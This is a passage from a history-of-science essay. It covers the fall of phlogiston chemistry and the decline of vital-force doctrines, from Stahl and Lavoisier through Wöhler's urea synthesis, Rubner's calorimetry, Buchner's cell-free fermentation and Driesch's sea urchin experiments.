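Lavoisier agreed with Cavendish that chemists could explain the phenomena with or without phlogiston, but he drew the opposite conclusion. In a 1785 essay he complained that chemists changed phlogiston's properties as the case required. Sometimes it had weight and sometimes it had none, sometimes it was free fire and sometimes fire combined with an earth, and sometimes it could pass through the walls of a vessel and sometimes it could not. He said they used it to explain both why substances are caustic and why they are not, and both transparency and opacity. He called it a veritable Proteus, after the Greek god who changed his shape to avoid capture.

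This was a fair description of the field. By then Macquer had identified phlogiston with the matter of light, Kirwan with inflammable air, and Cavendish with something that turned water into inflammable air. Blumenthal and Ladyman quote an earlier historian, J. R. Partington, who found that the new versions of the theory from about 1770 had nothing in common except that they differed from Stahl's. Chang replies that disagreement among phlogiston chemists was no reason for any one of them to change his mind, and that Lavoisier's allies also disagreed, for instance about whether light and caloric were separate substances. His first point holds for an individual such as Cavendish, whose own account of phlogiston was consistent. But within a few years Priestley published that dephlogisticated air was a compound of nitric acid and heat, that it was a simple substance, and that it was about nine-tenths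 water.

### Kirwan gives up

Kirwan offered the fullest defence of phlogiston in a book that Lavoisier and his colleagues published in French in 1788 with critical notes. Kirwan's English edition of 1789 printed the notes with his replies. He accepted that a metal takes up dephlogisticated air as it calcines, but held that this air combines with the metal's phlogiston inside the calx, forming fixed air at a low heat and water at a higher one.

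On this theory, heating a suitable calx should release fixed air. Many calxes did release it, because they had picked it up from the atmosphere or from a charcoal fire. But chemists could get none from a calx free of carbon, however much they heated it. Cavendish had already raised the difficulty in 1784. He had exploded inflammable air with common air over lime-water, which turns cloudy when it meets fixed air, and the lime-water stayed clear.

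Blumenthal and Ladyman regard the claim about fixed air as the fatal weakness of Kirwan's system. In 1791 Kirwan wrote letters renouncing phlogiston. Chang quotes a historian who says Kirwan was the last important European to defend it in public, but Chang disputes this.

Cavendish may have changed his mind earlier. In a postscript dated 2 April 1787, Kirwan reported that "Mr. Cavendish has renounced phlogiston", but Cavendish never said so in print. Jungnickel and McCormmach think that, if the report is true, he probably accepted something close to his own 1784 version of Lavoisier's theory and still had doubts about acids.

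### New names

In 1772 Guyton had tried to save phlogiston with an argument about buoyancy, but by 1787 he had accepted Lavoisier's theory. That year he, Lavoisier and their colleagues published a new system of chemical names. Old names such as "dephlogisticated air" had often presupposed phlogiston. The new names were meant to describe what substances were made of, so leaving phlogiston out of them also meant denying that it was a component of any substance.

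Cavendish disliked the new French chemical names. He wrote to his colleague Charles Blagden that nothing does more "to rivet a theory in the minds of learners" than basing all the names they use on it. He complained that if every chemist with a new theory brought a new language, nobody could follow the argument without first learning the theory. The German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg thought there was not yet enough evidence to settle the matter, and objected that the French were forcing people to choose too early.

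They had a point, because the new names also depended on a theory. Lavoisier made "oxygen" from the Greek for "acid-former" and reserved "oxygen gas" for the combination of oxygen with caloric, so anyone who used his terms strictly was committed to his views on acids and heat. But people soon used the words without thinking of the theory. Blagden, writing in 1794 about a dog in a physician's breathing apparatus, crossed out "dephlogisticated" and wrote "oxygenated". In a note from around 1800, Cavendish himself used "hydrogen", "carbon" and "oxygen", though he still wrote "phl. air" for nitrogen.

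### Caloric and acids

Lavoisier was wrong about both heat and acids. He took heat to be the effect of caloric, a weightless, elastic fluid that fills the spaces between the particles of bodies. Add enough of it to a solid and the solid melts, and with more still the liquid turns to gas. Oxygen gas was therefore oxygen plus a large amount of caloric. When charcoal or a metal took up the oxygen, the caloric came out as heat:

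oxygen gas (oxygen + caloric) + combustible = oxide + caloric

Lavoisier thought the matter of fire, which he called caloric, was in the air rather than in the burning body, where phlogiston chemists had placed it. Caloric was as impossible to isolate as phlogiston. When he calcined mercury, he saw none of the heat and light that his theory required. He explained that they came out too slowly over twelve days to notice and were lost in the heat of the furnace. This was reasonable, since iron burning in oxygen gives off plenty of both, but he criticized phlogiston chemists for explanations of this sort.

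Other cases were more serious problems for Lavoisier's theory. Gunpowder burns without air because it contains oxygen in solid form, but by his theory that oxygen should hold little caloric to release. Claude-Louis Berthollet, soon one of Lavoisier's closest allies, pressed him on this, and Chang judges that Lavoisier never found a good answer. Charcoal burns very hot, but burning it turns one gas into another, so it was not obvious why caloric would be released. In 1790 Johann Friedrich Westrumb showed that many substances burn in the gas now called chlorine, so oxygen was not necessary for burning.

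Lavoisier's theory that all acids contain oxygen also failed. Cavendish objected in 1784 that Lavoisier had no evidence of oxygen in marine acid (hydrochloric acid). Lavoisier expected better methods to extract it, and listed an undiscovered "muriatic radical" among his simple substances for what would remain. Humphry Davy later argued, correctly, that marine acid consists only of hydrogen and chlorine, and that chlorine is an element.

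Some chemists accepted oxygen but kept phlogiston to explain the heat and light of burning. Allchin, in *Phlogiston After Oxygen*, describes one of them, the Scottish geologist James Hutton. In the 1790s Hutton ranked oxygen among the greatest discoveries, but complained that Lavoisier's system accounts only for the fixed air (carbon dioxide) when coal burns. He thought phlogiston was sunlight that plants had stored and that coal releases when it burns. In his view, chemists who judged "with the balance in their hands" could never detect something without weight. His friend Joseph Black adopted the French system but still remarked that it takes "almost no notice of light".

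Allchin concludes that the chemical revolution was partly a change of subject, from heat and light to weight. That is slightly overstated, since Lavoisier opened his textbook with caloric and measured heat by the amount of ice it melted. But his best evidence was all about weight, and to explain heat he had replaced phlogiston with caloric, another weightless substance.

### Why chemists changed sides

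In 1796 Priestley, by then in America, wrote that few revolutions in science had been "so great, so sudden, and so general". Many historians have agreed with him, and philosophers have asked whether chemists had good reason to change.

Musgrave argued in 1976 that chemists had good reason to abandon phlogiston. He used the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea that scientists should prefer the research programme that keeps making successful new predictions. By this standard the phlogiston programme did well up to Priestley's 1783 experiments with lead, but afterwards its supporters only adjusted it to fit inconvenient results. Philip Kitcher reached a similar verdict in 1993 by following Kirwan's attempts to combine the absorption of oxygen with the release of phlogiston. Kitcher thought these attempts were reasonable but ended in contradictions with experiment.

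Chang accepts neither argument. Musgrave's argument requires new and successful predictions from Lavoisier's side after 1783, and Chang finds none that did not also follow from Cavendish's theory. For example, Lavoisier predicted that hot iron would turn steam into inflammable air, but as the last line of the table above shows, Cavendish's theory implied the same result, because the iron would give phlogiston to the steam. Lavoisier did not predict that burning hydrogen makes water but adopted that view after Cavendish's experiment, and his confident prediction that marine acid would yield oxygen failed. Chang objects that Kitcher examines the problems with Kirwan's theory closely but passes over Cavendish's theory of 1784, which did not have them.

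Chang also doubts that there was a sudden conversion to explain. He lists 24 men who resisted or hesitated: eleven die-hards such as Priestley and Hutton, eight fence-sitters such as Cavendish and Lichtenberg, and five younger critics such as Davy. He offers the list as a picture of dissent after Lavoisier's textbook of 1789, but by his own dates Torbern Bergman and Macquer died in 1784 and Scheele in 1786. Berthollet is included because he doubted Lavoisier's theory of acids, although he was the first French chemist to agree with Lavoisier that phlogiston should be abandoned. Chang also grants that most of the five younger critics did not believe in phlogiston. So the list is good evidence that many chemists rejected parts of Lavoisier's system, but much weaker evidence that phlogiston kept its supporters. It also doesn't show how many chemists sided with Lavoisier. In Germany, where phlogiston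 had many defenders, most of them had converted or stopped resisting by 1796.

Blumenthal and Ladyman compare the theories topic by topic as they stood in 1790 and 1791, covering gases, calcination, water, acids and heat, as well as general virtues such as consistency and testability. They insist on comparing whole theories, so a defender of phlogiston may not combine Cavendish's account of water with someone else's account of nitrogen. They find that the comparison began to favour Lavoisier's theory in 1785 and did so overwhelmingly by 1790 to 1791, roughly when chemists were changing sides. Chemists had different information and preconceptions, and there was no point at which the whole profession settled the question.

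On gases and calcination, Blumenthal and Ladyman have a better case than Chang. By 1790 the chemists who defended phlogiston held several different theories and rejected one another's, and the most coherent of these theories imitated Lavoisier's results without leading to new ones. Chang's case is strongest on heat and acids, where Lavoisier's claims already faced problems, and it was reasonable for Black to accept the new chemistry while reserving judgment on light. In 1800 Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, warned the astronomer William Herschel that the French system "already totters on its base". He advised Herschel to write "radiant heat" instead of "caloric", and Herschel did.

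In 1800 William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle split water with an electric current. The hydrogen and oxygen appeared at separate wires almost two inches apart, which puzzled them and left room to doubt that water was a compound. The young German physicist Johann Wilhelm Ritter concluded that water was an element that became hydrogen by taking up negative electricity and oxygen by taking up positive. This is very nearly Cavendish's theory of 1784, with negative electricity in place of phlogiston.

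Phlogiston still did not come back. Chang's persuasive explanation is that chemists were coming to think of bodies as built from stable components that keep their weight through every reaction, while phlogiston belonged to the older chemistry of principles. Lavoisier and his allies had also campaigned skilfully, with their own journal and their own chemical names, but a mere fashion should have faded after his execution in 1794. Caloric and the acid-forming oxygen belonged to the older chemistry too, and chemists eventually gave up both, keeping oxygen as a component with a definite weight. Davy considered reviving phlogiston, and in 1809 George Smith Gibbes, a doctor in Bath, announced that Davy's discoveries had proved Lavoisier wrong, but few chemists followed him.

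## Vital force in medicine and chemistry, 1700 to 1850

Georg Ernst Stahl, who introduced phlogiston to chemistry, was also a physician, and in medicine he argued against the mechanists that the soul governs the body. In the seventeenth century Descartes had claimed that animals and human bodies are machines that differ from man-made ones only in being more complicated. *Vitalism* (Bechtel and Richardson 1998) describes the doctrines of that name as a reaction to this claim. Critics of this view pointed to things that matter in motion did not seem able to do by itself, such as develop from an egg, perceive, or keep itself alive. Some attributed these abilities to a vital force, while others wrote of a soul, a vital principle or vital properties. Later writers put these different ideas under one label.

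### Stahl's soul

In 1706 Stahl complained that nobody who offered a theory of the human body had defined life or even mentioned it. His own answer drew on the fact that a corpse soon rots, although it consists of the same materials as the living body. According to the *Histoire de la Medecine depuis son Origine jusqu'au XIX. Siecle*, Stahl held that life consists in keeping the body's fluids intact and properly mixed, and that the immaterial soul does this directly. He thought the soul makes the lungs breathe, the heart beat and the stomach digest, and that the body exists only as its instrument. This doctrine is known as animism.

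The philosopher Leibniz agreed with Stahl that organisms are a special kind of thing, but denied that the soul interferes with the body's motions. Stahl published their dispute in 1720, after Leibniz's death, and insisted that the soul's appetites cause the vital motions. The historian of philosophy Charles Wolfe, in *Vitalism in early modern medical and philosophical thought*, sees this dispute as a turning point because the line between living and non-living things had rarely been controversial before.

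Stahl had much better evidence for phlogiston than for the soul. He believed he could move phlogiston from charcoal to a calx and then burn it off again, but he had no comparable operation for the soul. He inferred the soul from the fact that living bodies do not rot, which is equally compatible with any other cause that stops working at death.

### Bees on a branch

In the second half of the eighteenth century, physicians at the medical faculty of Montpellier, in southern France, shared Stahl's dissatisfaction with treating the body as a machine, but most rejected his appeal to the soul. Jean-Joseph Ménuret de Chambaud, who wrote many of the medical articles in Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie*, ridiculed the Stahlian idea that a farsighted soul makes a patient ill for his own good.

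In 1751, Théophile de Bordeu argued that each gland has a kind of sensation, almost a taste of its own, by which it accepts some substances and rejects others. He compared the whole body to a swarm of bees hanging from a branch. The bees form a fairly solid mass by holding on to their neighbours, with no queen and nothing outside the swarm to keep them together. If one bee lets go or pushes too hard, it disturbs the rest. In the same way, each organ has its own action, health is the harmony among these actions, and illness follows when one organ slackens or overpowers another.

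Bordeu wrote that an ever-vigilant "conservative force" directs all living parts, which sounds like Stahl's soul under another name. But he immediately asked whether this force belonged to matter itself or arose from the way matter is combined, and he answered that he could offer only metaphors and comparisons.

Paul-Joseph Barthez, the best known of the group, wrote of a "vital principle". In the second edition of his main book, in 1806, he added a chapter of sceptical considerations about it and explained that he had personified it only for ease of argument. His model was Newton, who had derived a great deal from "gravitation" without saying what gravity is. Barthez hoped to treat life as a similar unknown and work out how digestion, sensation and the rest depend on it, but unlike Newton, he had no equation. Withington, in *Medical History from the Earliest Times* (1893), wrote that Barthez's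 followers reasonably asked what use the vital principle was if it explained nothing. They then turned it into a spiritual being that lives in the body, which brought them back close to Stahl.

Around 1800 Charles-Louis Dumas, soon to be dean at Montpellier, began calling the school's teaching "vitalism" to stress its unity. Barthez objected, writing that he did not wish to lead the "Sect of the Vitalists".

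### Bichat's tissues

The Swiss physiologist Albrecht von Haller had meanwhile tried to find by experiment which parts of the body have which powers. The *Report of the Fourth Meeting of the British Association* (1834) describes his reasoning about muscles. Stimulating a nerve moves the muscle it runs to, but the nerve itself stays still. Haller concluded that the nerve could not give the muscle a power of movement it lacked, so the power must belong to the muscle. He called this power irritability, found it strongest in the heart, and attributed a second power, sensibility, to the brain and nerves.

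Xavier Bichat, a Paris anatomist who died in 1802 aged thirty, extended this approach to the whole body. He sorted its solid parts into 21 kinds of tissue and explained each organ's function by the sensibility and contractility of its tissues. *Xavier Bichat and the renovation of the pathological anatomy* describes his two grades of sensibility. Organic sensibility is the ability to receive an impression, as when an organ responds to the fluid passing through it. Animal sensibility also includes the ability to carry the impression to the brain, which may or may not act on it.

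Bichat thought that one undefined principle behind all of life was useless to physiologists, who should study properties they could observe, such as sensibility and contractility. But he did not expect anyone to explain these properties by physics or chemistry. He argued that living tissue behaves irregularly, whereas physical forces act uniformly, and that living tissue survives in conditions where those forces alone would destroy it. He defined life as the set of functions that resist death. In his view, God had given gravity, elasticity and chemical affinity to matter in general, and had also given sensibility and contractility to a portion of it.

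François Magendie repeated many of Bichat's experiments but drew a different conclusion. In 1809 he proposed studying sensibility and contractility as functions, each with steps that an experimenter could trace, rather than treating them as basic properties. Some people called him a vitalist too, because he admitted that many of these steps were still out of reach. Wolfe's *Vitalism* (2022) notes that people regularly used the label this way. Bichat thought the Montpellier physicians had been too philosophical and had known too little anatomy, and Claude Bernard later criticised Bichat as a vitalist, yet each of these men described distinctively vital properties himself.

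### Liebig's force

The German chemist Justus Liebig was the leading authority on the chemistry of food, farming and the body when he published *Animal Chemistry; or Organic Chemistry in Its Application to Physiology and Pathology* in 1842. He analysed food, the products absorbed from it and the waste to trace how animals break down what they eat. He thought something had to regulate these reactions, and he called it vital force. In his account, this force is at rest in a seed or an egg until moisture, air or impregnation sets it in motion, and it then produces growth.

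In *Animal Chemistry*, Liebig concluded that the vital force of a living tissue must be stronger than the chemical attraction that holds the elements of food together, because the tissue rearranges those elements. If the two forces were equal, nothing would happen, and if the attraction were stronger, the tissue itself would be altered. He saw no reason why vital force should not be a property of certain material bodies, like gravity or chemical affinity, that appears when their particles are arranged in a certain way.

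Some readers thought Liebig gave the vital principle too small a role. In *On Vital Organic Chemistry*, an American professor named Caldwell complained that Liebig had nowhere clearly recognised it as the great shaping power that carries out heaven's laws in the body. The editors of the journal that had printed Caldwell's paper replied in *Professor Caldwell and Animal Chemistry* (1844) that he had conceded the main point. He had compared the vital principle to a general and chemistry to the soldiers who do everything under his orders, which the editors thought was precisely Liebig's doctrine.

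The editors were right that both men put vital force in control, but Caldwell had seen a real difference. Liebig's force opposed other forces and could overcome them or be overcome, so it had to have a magnitude. That made it a much better scientific idea than Stahl's soul, but also more vulnerable once physicists learned to track energy quantitatively.

### Substance, function and attitude

*From substantival to functional vitalism and beyond* (Wolfe, 2011) distinguishes substantival from functional vitalism. A substantival vitalist believes that a vital force exists, either as a cause within nature or as something outside the physical world. Stahl is Wolfe's main example from this period. A functional vitalist tries to describe living bodies in a way that captures their distinctive abilities better than a purely mechanical model can. Wolfe places Bordeu and Ménuret in this group, and treats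 the comparison of the body to a swarm of bees as one such description.

Wolfe finds a later form, attitudinal vitalism, in the twentieth-century French philosopher Georges Canguilhem. On this view, vitalism is a stance that living things require of anyone who studies them. Canguilhem suggested that a vitalist is someone led to think about life by contemplating an egg rather than by handling a hoist or a bellows. He also said that vitalism cannot be refuted in the way phlogiston was.

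Stahl and Liebig made claims about what exists, and those claims could turn out to be false. Canguilhem is right that no experiment refutes an attitude, but the same is true of an attitude to fire, and nobody would count that as a defence of phlogiston. Wolfe himself complains that Canguilhem never makes clear whether he thinks life is a special kind of thing or only that we have to approach it in a special way.

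Functional vitalism is a more interesting exception. When Bordeu wrote that glands are selective, or Bichat that muscle contracts, they were partly reporting what needed explaining, so sensibility and contractility were closer to the explanandum than to the explanans. Physiologists still measure contractility in heart muscle, although they no longer think it is a basic force. Its history looks more like that of light, which was explained, than that of demons, which were discarded.

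Bichat and Liebig don't fit the scheme neatly. Bichat meant his vital properties as observable facts about tissues, but he also treated them, like gravity, as basic properties of matter. Liebig believed in a vital force that has causal effects, which makes him a substantival vitalist by Wolfe's definition, but his force resembles magnetism more than an immaterial soul.

### What Wöhler mixed

The best-known story about the end of vital force begins with the chemist Friedrich Wöhler. In 1824, soon after studying in Sweden with the chemist Jacob Berzelius, he treated cyanogen gas with ammonia solution. This produced oxalic acid, which occurs naturally in rhubarb, and a white crystalline substance that he could not identify.

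The white substance kept appearing whenever he tried to make ammonium cyanate, a salt of ammonia and cyanic acid. One method was to mix silver cyanate with a solution of ammonium chloride. The two should exchange partners, so that silver chloride drops out as a solid and ammonium cyanate stays in solution. In modern notation, this is what he expected and what he got:

expected: AgNCO + NH₄Cl → AgCl + NH₄NCO (ammonium cyanate)

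obtained: AgNCO + NH₄Cl → AgCl + CO(NH₂)₂ (urea)

Wöhler made larger amounts of the substance from lead cyanate and ammonia solution, which gave him clear crystals, often more than an inch long. *On the Artificial Production of Urea* (1828) describes how he identified them. An ammonium salt should give off ammonia when treated with caustic soda, and a cyanate should break down in acid, but the crystals did neither. He then guessed that they might be similar to the plant substances that form salts with acids, but only nitric acid had any effect on them. It precipitated glistening scales, so acidic that he nearly took the original substance for an acid, until he neutralised the scales and recovered his crystals unchanged. Urea, then known only from animal sources, reacts with nitric acid in the same way. He compared his crystals with pure urea from urine and found no difference.

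Wöhler also checked the composition. The English chemist William Prout had analysed urea, and Wöhler calculated what ammonium cyanate should contain if it included some water, as other ammonium salts do.

| Element | Urea, as Prout analysed it (%) | Ammonium cyanate with water, as Wöhler calculated it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 46.650 | 46.78 |
| Carbon | 19.975 | 20.19 |
| Hydrogen | 6.670 | 6.59 |
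| Oxygen | 26.650 | 26.24 |

The salt he had tried to make and the urea he had made contained the same elements in the same proportions. This was startling because most chemists of the 1820s assumed that each set of proportions belonged to a single compound. Wöhler and Liebig had already run into one apparent exception. According to the biographical entry *Wöhler, Friedrich*, Liebig had analysed the explosive silver fulminate, and when Wöhler reported the same composition for the stable silver cyanate, Liebig at first refused to believe it. Berzelius later named the phenomenon isomerism.

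On 22 February 1828 Wöhler wrote to Berzelius that he could make urea "without need of a kidney or even an animal". He explained that he had wanted to see whether the same elements could combine in the same proportions but in different ways. In the published paper he called his urea "artificial" several times and described it as an animal substance made from inorganic materials, but he did not mention vital force.

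### Why urea did not refute vital force

Ramberg (2000), in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, reduces the popular story to a syllogism:

1. Only vital forces can produce organic compounds.
2. Wöhler made urea, an organic compound, from inorganic sources.
3. Therefore the idea of a vital force must be wrong.

Ramberg points out that this argument is invalid. Together, the two premises imply that a vital force was at work in Wöhler's flask. Someone who finds that absurd can use the second premise to reject the first, but this shows only that chemists can make at least one organic compound without a vital force, and a vital force may still exist.

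Wöhler himself questioned the second premise. He asked Berzelius whether the experiment really made an organic substance from inorganic ones, because chemists always prepared cyanic acid and ammonia from something that had once been organic. He added that a *Naturphilosoph*, a follower of the speculative German philosophy of nature, would say that some of the organic had survived in the animal charcoal. Wöhler despised that philosophy and, according to Ramberg, was sneering at what a vitalist would say. In 1944 the historian Douglas McKie raised the same objection in earnest, and others replied that Carl Wilhelm Scheele had long before prepared both ingredients from truly inorganic materials. Chemists and historians argued about this for twenty years, but the syllogism fails whichever side is right.

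The larger problem is that few of the doctrines described above depended on the first premise. Stahl wanted to know why living bodies do not rot, Bordeu how organs work together, and Bichat why tissues feel and contract. Making urea answered none of these questions. In 1964 Timothy Lipman pointed out that chemists of the time distinguished organic bodies, meaning single substances such as urea, from organised bodies, meaning whole plants and animals. No one had made an organised body. Wolfe likewise concludes that the synthesis falsified just one variant of vitalism, the claim that living things consist only of compounds that cannot be made from inorganic ones.

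Liebig is the best example of a chemist who welcomed the synthesis of urea and evidently saw no conflict between it and vital force. In 1837 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that Wöhler had made urea "without the assistance of the vital functions", that this opened a new era in science, and that chemists would one day make many similar substances. Five years later he published his theory of vital force.

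### How chemists received it

Berzelius replied to Wöhler with jokes about achieving immortality through urine. He found it odd that the acid and the ammonia completely lost the character of a salt when they combined. The French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas praised the discovery in 1830 because it might help explain how atoms could be arranged differently in two compounds. The physiologist Johannes Müller accepted the synthesis but doubted that urea was a true organic compound. Ramberg reports that 43 known letters between Wöhler and Liebig from 1829 to 1833 mention urea, and that none of them refers to the synthesis or its effect on vitalism.

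In the 1837 edition of his textbook, Berzelius wrote a 26-page introduction to organic chemistry. He described a vital force that lay entirely outside the inorganic elements, and did not mention Wöhler or urea. Only a year earlier, as Bechtel and Richardson note, he had denied that living matter has any special force. He did not base either position on urea. Bechtel and Richardson suggest that he expected chemistry to explain the reactions inside organisms but not how an organism takes shape.

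Ramberg also mentions the historian Alan Rocke's suggestion that chemists may have already given up vital force by 1828, and said little about the synthesis because it didn't surprise them in that respect. This would explain their silence, but it is hard to reconcile with what Berzelius wrote in 1837 and Liebig in 1842.

### How the legend grew

The story reached print about fifteen years after the experiment, in Hermann Kopp's history of chemistry (1843–1847). Kopp wrote that Wöhler had destroyed the accepted distinction between organic and inorganic bodies, but did not say he had destroyed belief in vital force. Hermann Kolbe, a pupil of Wöhler's who had made acetic acid from inorganic materials in the 1840s, gave the story its standard form in his textbook of 1854. He wrote that the "natural dividing wall" between the two kinds of compound had come down, and redefined organic chemistry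 as the study of compounds containing carbon. Ramberg thinks Kopp and Kolbe probably heard the story from Wöhler or Liebig, which is plausible because they knew one another well, but he has no letter that proves it.

Later writers gave Wöhler's synthesis of urea greater importance. August Wilhelm Hofmann's obituary of Wöhler called it an epochal discovery that chemists had greeted with jubilation. *Crucibles*, a 1931 popular history by Bernard Jaffe, portrayed Wöhler as a crusader who tried again and again to discredit the vital force until "one afternoon the miracle happened". In fact, Wöhler had been trying to make a salt. McKie wrote that "those who believe Wohler drove vitalism out of organic chemistry will believe anything".

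Ramberg surveyed 33 American textbooks of organic chemistry published between 1922 and 1996. Thirty of them, or 91 per cent, name Wöhler and the synthesis. Not all thirty repeat the legend, since their accounts range from the synthesis having no effect on vitalism to its ending vitalism on its own. Twenty-one mention vital force or a gulf between organic and inorganic chemistry, and sixteen credit other syntheses, usually Kolbe's, with a part in its downfall. The percentages are rough because Ramberg used the books he could find. He found almost no sign in the books of what historians had written about the episode.

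He gives several reasons why the story survived. Textbook authors copy one another, and few chemists know the history of chemistry. The story also gives organic chemists a founding hero and a date, and in the nineteenth century it placed the origin of their science in Germany. Wöhler had reported making oxalic acid, a plant product, four years before he identified his white crystals as urea. No legend grew up around that earlier work, which supports this account. Oxalic acid behaved like an ordinary inorganic acid, so chemists may not have thought of it as organic.

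The legend still circulates. McGill's *A Vital Force*, a short page from the university's science-communication office, begins by stating that a single experiment in 1828 destroyed vitalism, and LibreTexts' *The Death of Vitalism* tells biology students the same story. Some sceptics have erred in the other direction. In 1969 the biologist Peter Medawar referred in The New York Review of Books to "Wöhler's mythical synthesis of urea", and a reader objected that Wöhler really had made urea.

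## How vital force lost its uses in physiology and biology, 1845 to 1966

Liebig's vital force had to have a definite strength, and in 1845 the German physician Julius Robert Mayer asked where an animal would get this force. Mayer had sailed to the Dutch East Indies as a ship's doctor in 1840, and when he bled sailors there, the blood from their veins was surprisingly red. He supposed that a body in the tropics loses less heat, so it burns less food to stay warm and leaves more oxygen in the blood. This led him to the idea that heat and motion are forms of a single quantity, now called energy, which nothing can create or destroy.

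On this view a plant stores energy from sunlight, and an animal gets its energy by eating plants or other animals. Liebig had taught that a muscle works by using up its own substance. Mayer calculated that, if so, a labourer's muscles would last about eighty days and his heart about eight. Mayer concluded that muscles burn fuel from the blood, and that living things only transform energy.

### Balancing an animal's energy

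Hermann Helmholtz, then an army doctor, published a general statement of the conservation of energy in 1847, starting from the assumption that perpetual motion is impossible. Many physiologists had believed, as he recalled in a lecture of 1861, that a vital principle holds the body's physical and chemical forces in check during life and releases them at death. Stahl had explained in much the same way why corpses rot. But an agent that could switch forces off and on would provide free work. If it could switch off the pull of gravity on a stone, an animal could lift the stone without effort, let gravity return, and use the falling stone to turn a mill. If that is impossible, the animal's accounts have to balance:

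energy in food − energy in waste = heat + work + energy stored in the body

If a vital force supplied energy of its own, a body would give out more energy than it took in. In 1848 Helmholtz showed that frog muscles cut off from their blood supply warm by between a tenth and a fifth of a degree when made to contract for two or three minutes, so muscle produces heat by itself.

That year his friend Emil du Bois-Reymond, who studied the electricity of nerves and muscles, attacked vital force in the preface to his main work. He argued that forces are not separate things that can be harnessed to matter and unharnessed again, like horses to a cart. A particle of iron is the same thing in a meteorite, in the wheel of a railway engine or in a blood cell passing through a poet's temples. This argument works well against Stahl's soul, which leaves the body at death. It is weaker against Liebig, who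 had tied vital force to the arrangement of particles, because experiment has to settle whether arrangement can bring out new forces. Du Bois-Reymond later denied that science would ever explain consciousness.

Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace had already measured the heat of animals and concluded, as Bechtel and Richardson recount, that respiration is slow combustion. Their guinea pig, in a chamber packed with ice, melted 13 ounces of it in ten hours. Burning enough charcoal to produce the fixed air (carbon dioxide) it breathed out would have melted about ten and a half. In the 1820s Pierre Louis Dulong and César Despretz could attribute only some 70 to 90 per cent of an animal's heat to this combustion, so believers in vital heat could still use it to explain the rest.

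Max Rubner, a German physiologist, closed the gap in 1894. He kept dogs in a chamber that measured the heat they gave off, and collected their carbon dioxide, urine and faeces to work out how much protein and fat they had burned. The body does not burn protein completely. It excretes the nitrogen mostly as urea, which still contains energy, so Rubner subtracted that energy. Over 45 days, on which the dogs fasted or ate meat, fat or both, he calculated 17,406 kilocalories and measured 17,350, a difference of about a third of one per cent. His worst result, from two days of fasting, was out by about 3 per cent. The American chemist Wilbur Atwater soon got equally good agreement in experiments on people.

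Rubner's results meant that a vital force could supply no more energy than measurement error might hide, but they did not rule out one that directed the body's chemistry without adding energy.

### Fermentation without living yeast

Energy measurements also reveal little about how a cell carries out a reaction, and for most of the nineteenth century the fermentation of sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide seemed to need a living organism. In the 1830s Charles Cagniard-Latour, Theodor Schwann and Friedrich Kützing independently reported that yeast consists of living cells. In his Nobel lecture, *Cell-free fermentation*, Buchner (1907) describes how badly chemists received the idea. Berzelius called it a scientific-poetic fiction. Liebig and Wöhler published a satire in which tiny yeast animals swallow sugar, then pass alcohol from the gut and carbon dioxide from the urinary organs.

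Liebig saw no inconsistency in believing in vital force while mocking the idea that yeast was alive. He thought fermentation was decomposition, which chemistry ought to explain easily, and kept vital force for harder cases such as growth.

From 1858 Louis Pasteur showed that fermentation happens only where living cells are present and that the cells ferment sugar when they lack oxygen. He called fermentation "life without air" and a vital action. He also showed that heated broth stays sterile unless something contaminates it, which meant that new microbes always come from existing ones. According to Bechtel and Richardson, vitalists took both findings as evidence that living things differ fundamentally from everything else.

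The rival explanation was that yeast contains an enzyme, a substance that brings about a chemical change, as pepsin in the stomach breaks down protein. Moritz Traube proposed this in the same year, 1858, but nobody could extract the enzyme. Pasteur tried and failed. He wrote that he neither accepted nor rejected the idea, a more cautious position than his reputation as a vitalist suggests. In 1846 another chemist, Lüdersdorff, had crushed yeast under a glass roller, taking an hour per gram, and found that it produced no gas when he added sugar.

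Half a century later, Eduard Buchner succeeded in fermenting sugar without yeast cells. *Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* (1897) describes his method. He mixed a kilogram of brewer's yeast with the same weight of quartz sand and 250 grams of kieselguhr, a powdery rock made of fossil algae. He ground the mixture until it was moist, a sign that the cells had burst, then added water, wrapped the paste in cloth and squeezed it in a hydraulic press at 400 to 500 atmospheres. Two pressings gave half a litre of clear yellow juice. When he added a strong sugar solution, carbon dioxide began to bubble off within an hour, sometimes within fifteen minutes, and continued for days. In two runs he also measured the alcohol, which came to 1.2 grams and 2.1 grams after he subtracted what the yeast might have carried over from the brewery.

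The juice fermented cane sugar, glucose, fructose and maltose, but not lactose or mannitol, which living brewer's yeast cannot ferment either. Some cells might have survived in the juice, so Buchner passed it through a filter fine enough to hold back every yeast cell. It still fermented sterilised sugar, though it took a day to start. He saturated the mixture with chloroform, and it went on fermenting. Under the microscope, the cloudiness was clotted protein. He concluded that fermentation does not need cells, only a dissolved substance, almost certainly a protein, which he named zymase.

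One could still object that fragments of living matter had passed through the filter, but by 1907 Buchner had several answers. Toluene stops living yeast from fermenting but does not stop the juice, although naked fragments ought to be more vulnerable than whole cells. The juice could also be dried to a powder, or precipitated with alcohol and ether, and still ferment sugar afterwards. When other researchers added ten times as many yeast cells as the juice normally contained to a concentrated sugar solution, no fermentation occurred.

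Over the next forty years biochemists found that zymase, which Buchner had thought was a single substance, was about a dozen enzymes that each carry out one step of fermentation. Pasteur was right that in nature fermentation happens only where there is yeast or some other microbe, because only living cells make the enzymes. But the reaction itself is ordinary chemistry, and it continues in a bottle after the cells are dead.

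### Driesch's sea urchins

Explaining how an egg becomes an animal was much harder. In 1888 the embryologist Wilhelm Roux destroyed one cell of two-cell frog embryos with a hot needle. In about a fifth of cases, the other cell kept developing and formed half an embryo. Roux thought of the embryo as a mosaic, in which each daughter cell receives only some of the hereditary material and so can build only its own part of the body. August Weismann had a similar theory.

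In 1891 Hans Driesch, a young German zoologist, tried the same thing with sea urchins, whose eggs are transparent, quick to develop and very tough. He put two-cell embryos in a small glass tube and shook them until the cells came apart. *Von der Entwicklungsbiologie zum Neovitalismus* (Holstein, 2025) quotes Driesch's recollection. Each cell at first divided as it would have beside its partner, forming half of a hollow ball. Then the half-ball closed up and became a complete larva of half the usual size. Driesch was so astonished that he suspected a mistake and repeated the experiment many times.

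Roux replied that the cells must carry reserve hereditary material for emergencies. Driesch answered that Roux's theory was a pyramid standing on its point, with extra hypotheses piled above a small base and Driesch's own simple results on top (Bolduc, 2023, *On the Heuristic Value of Hans Driesch's Vitalism*).

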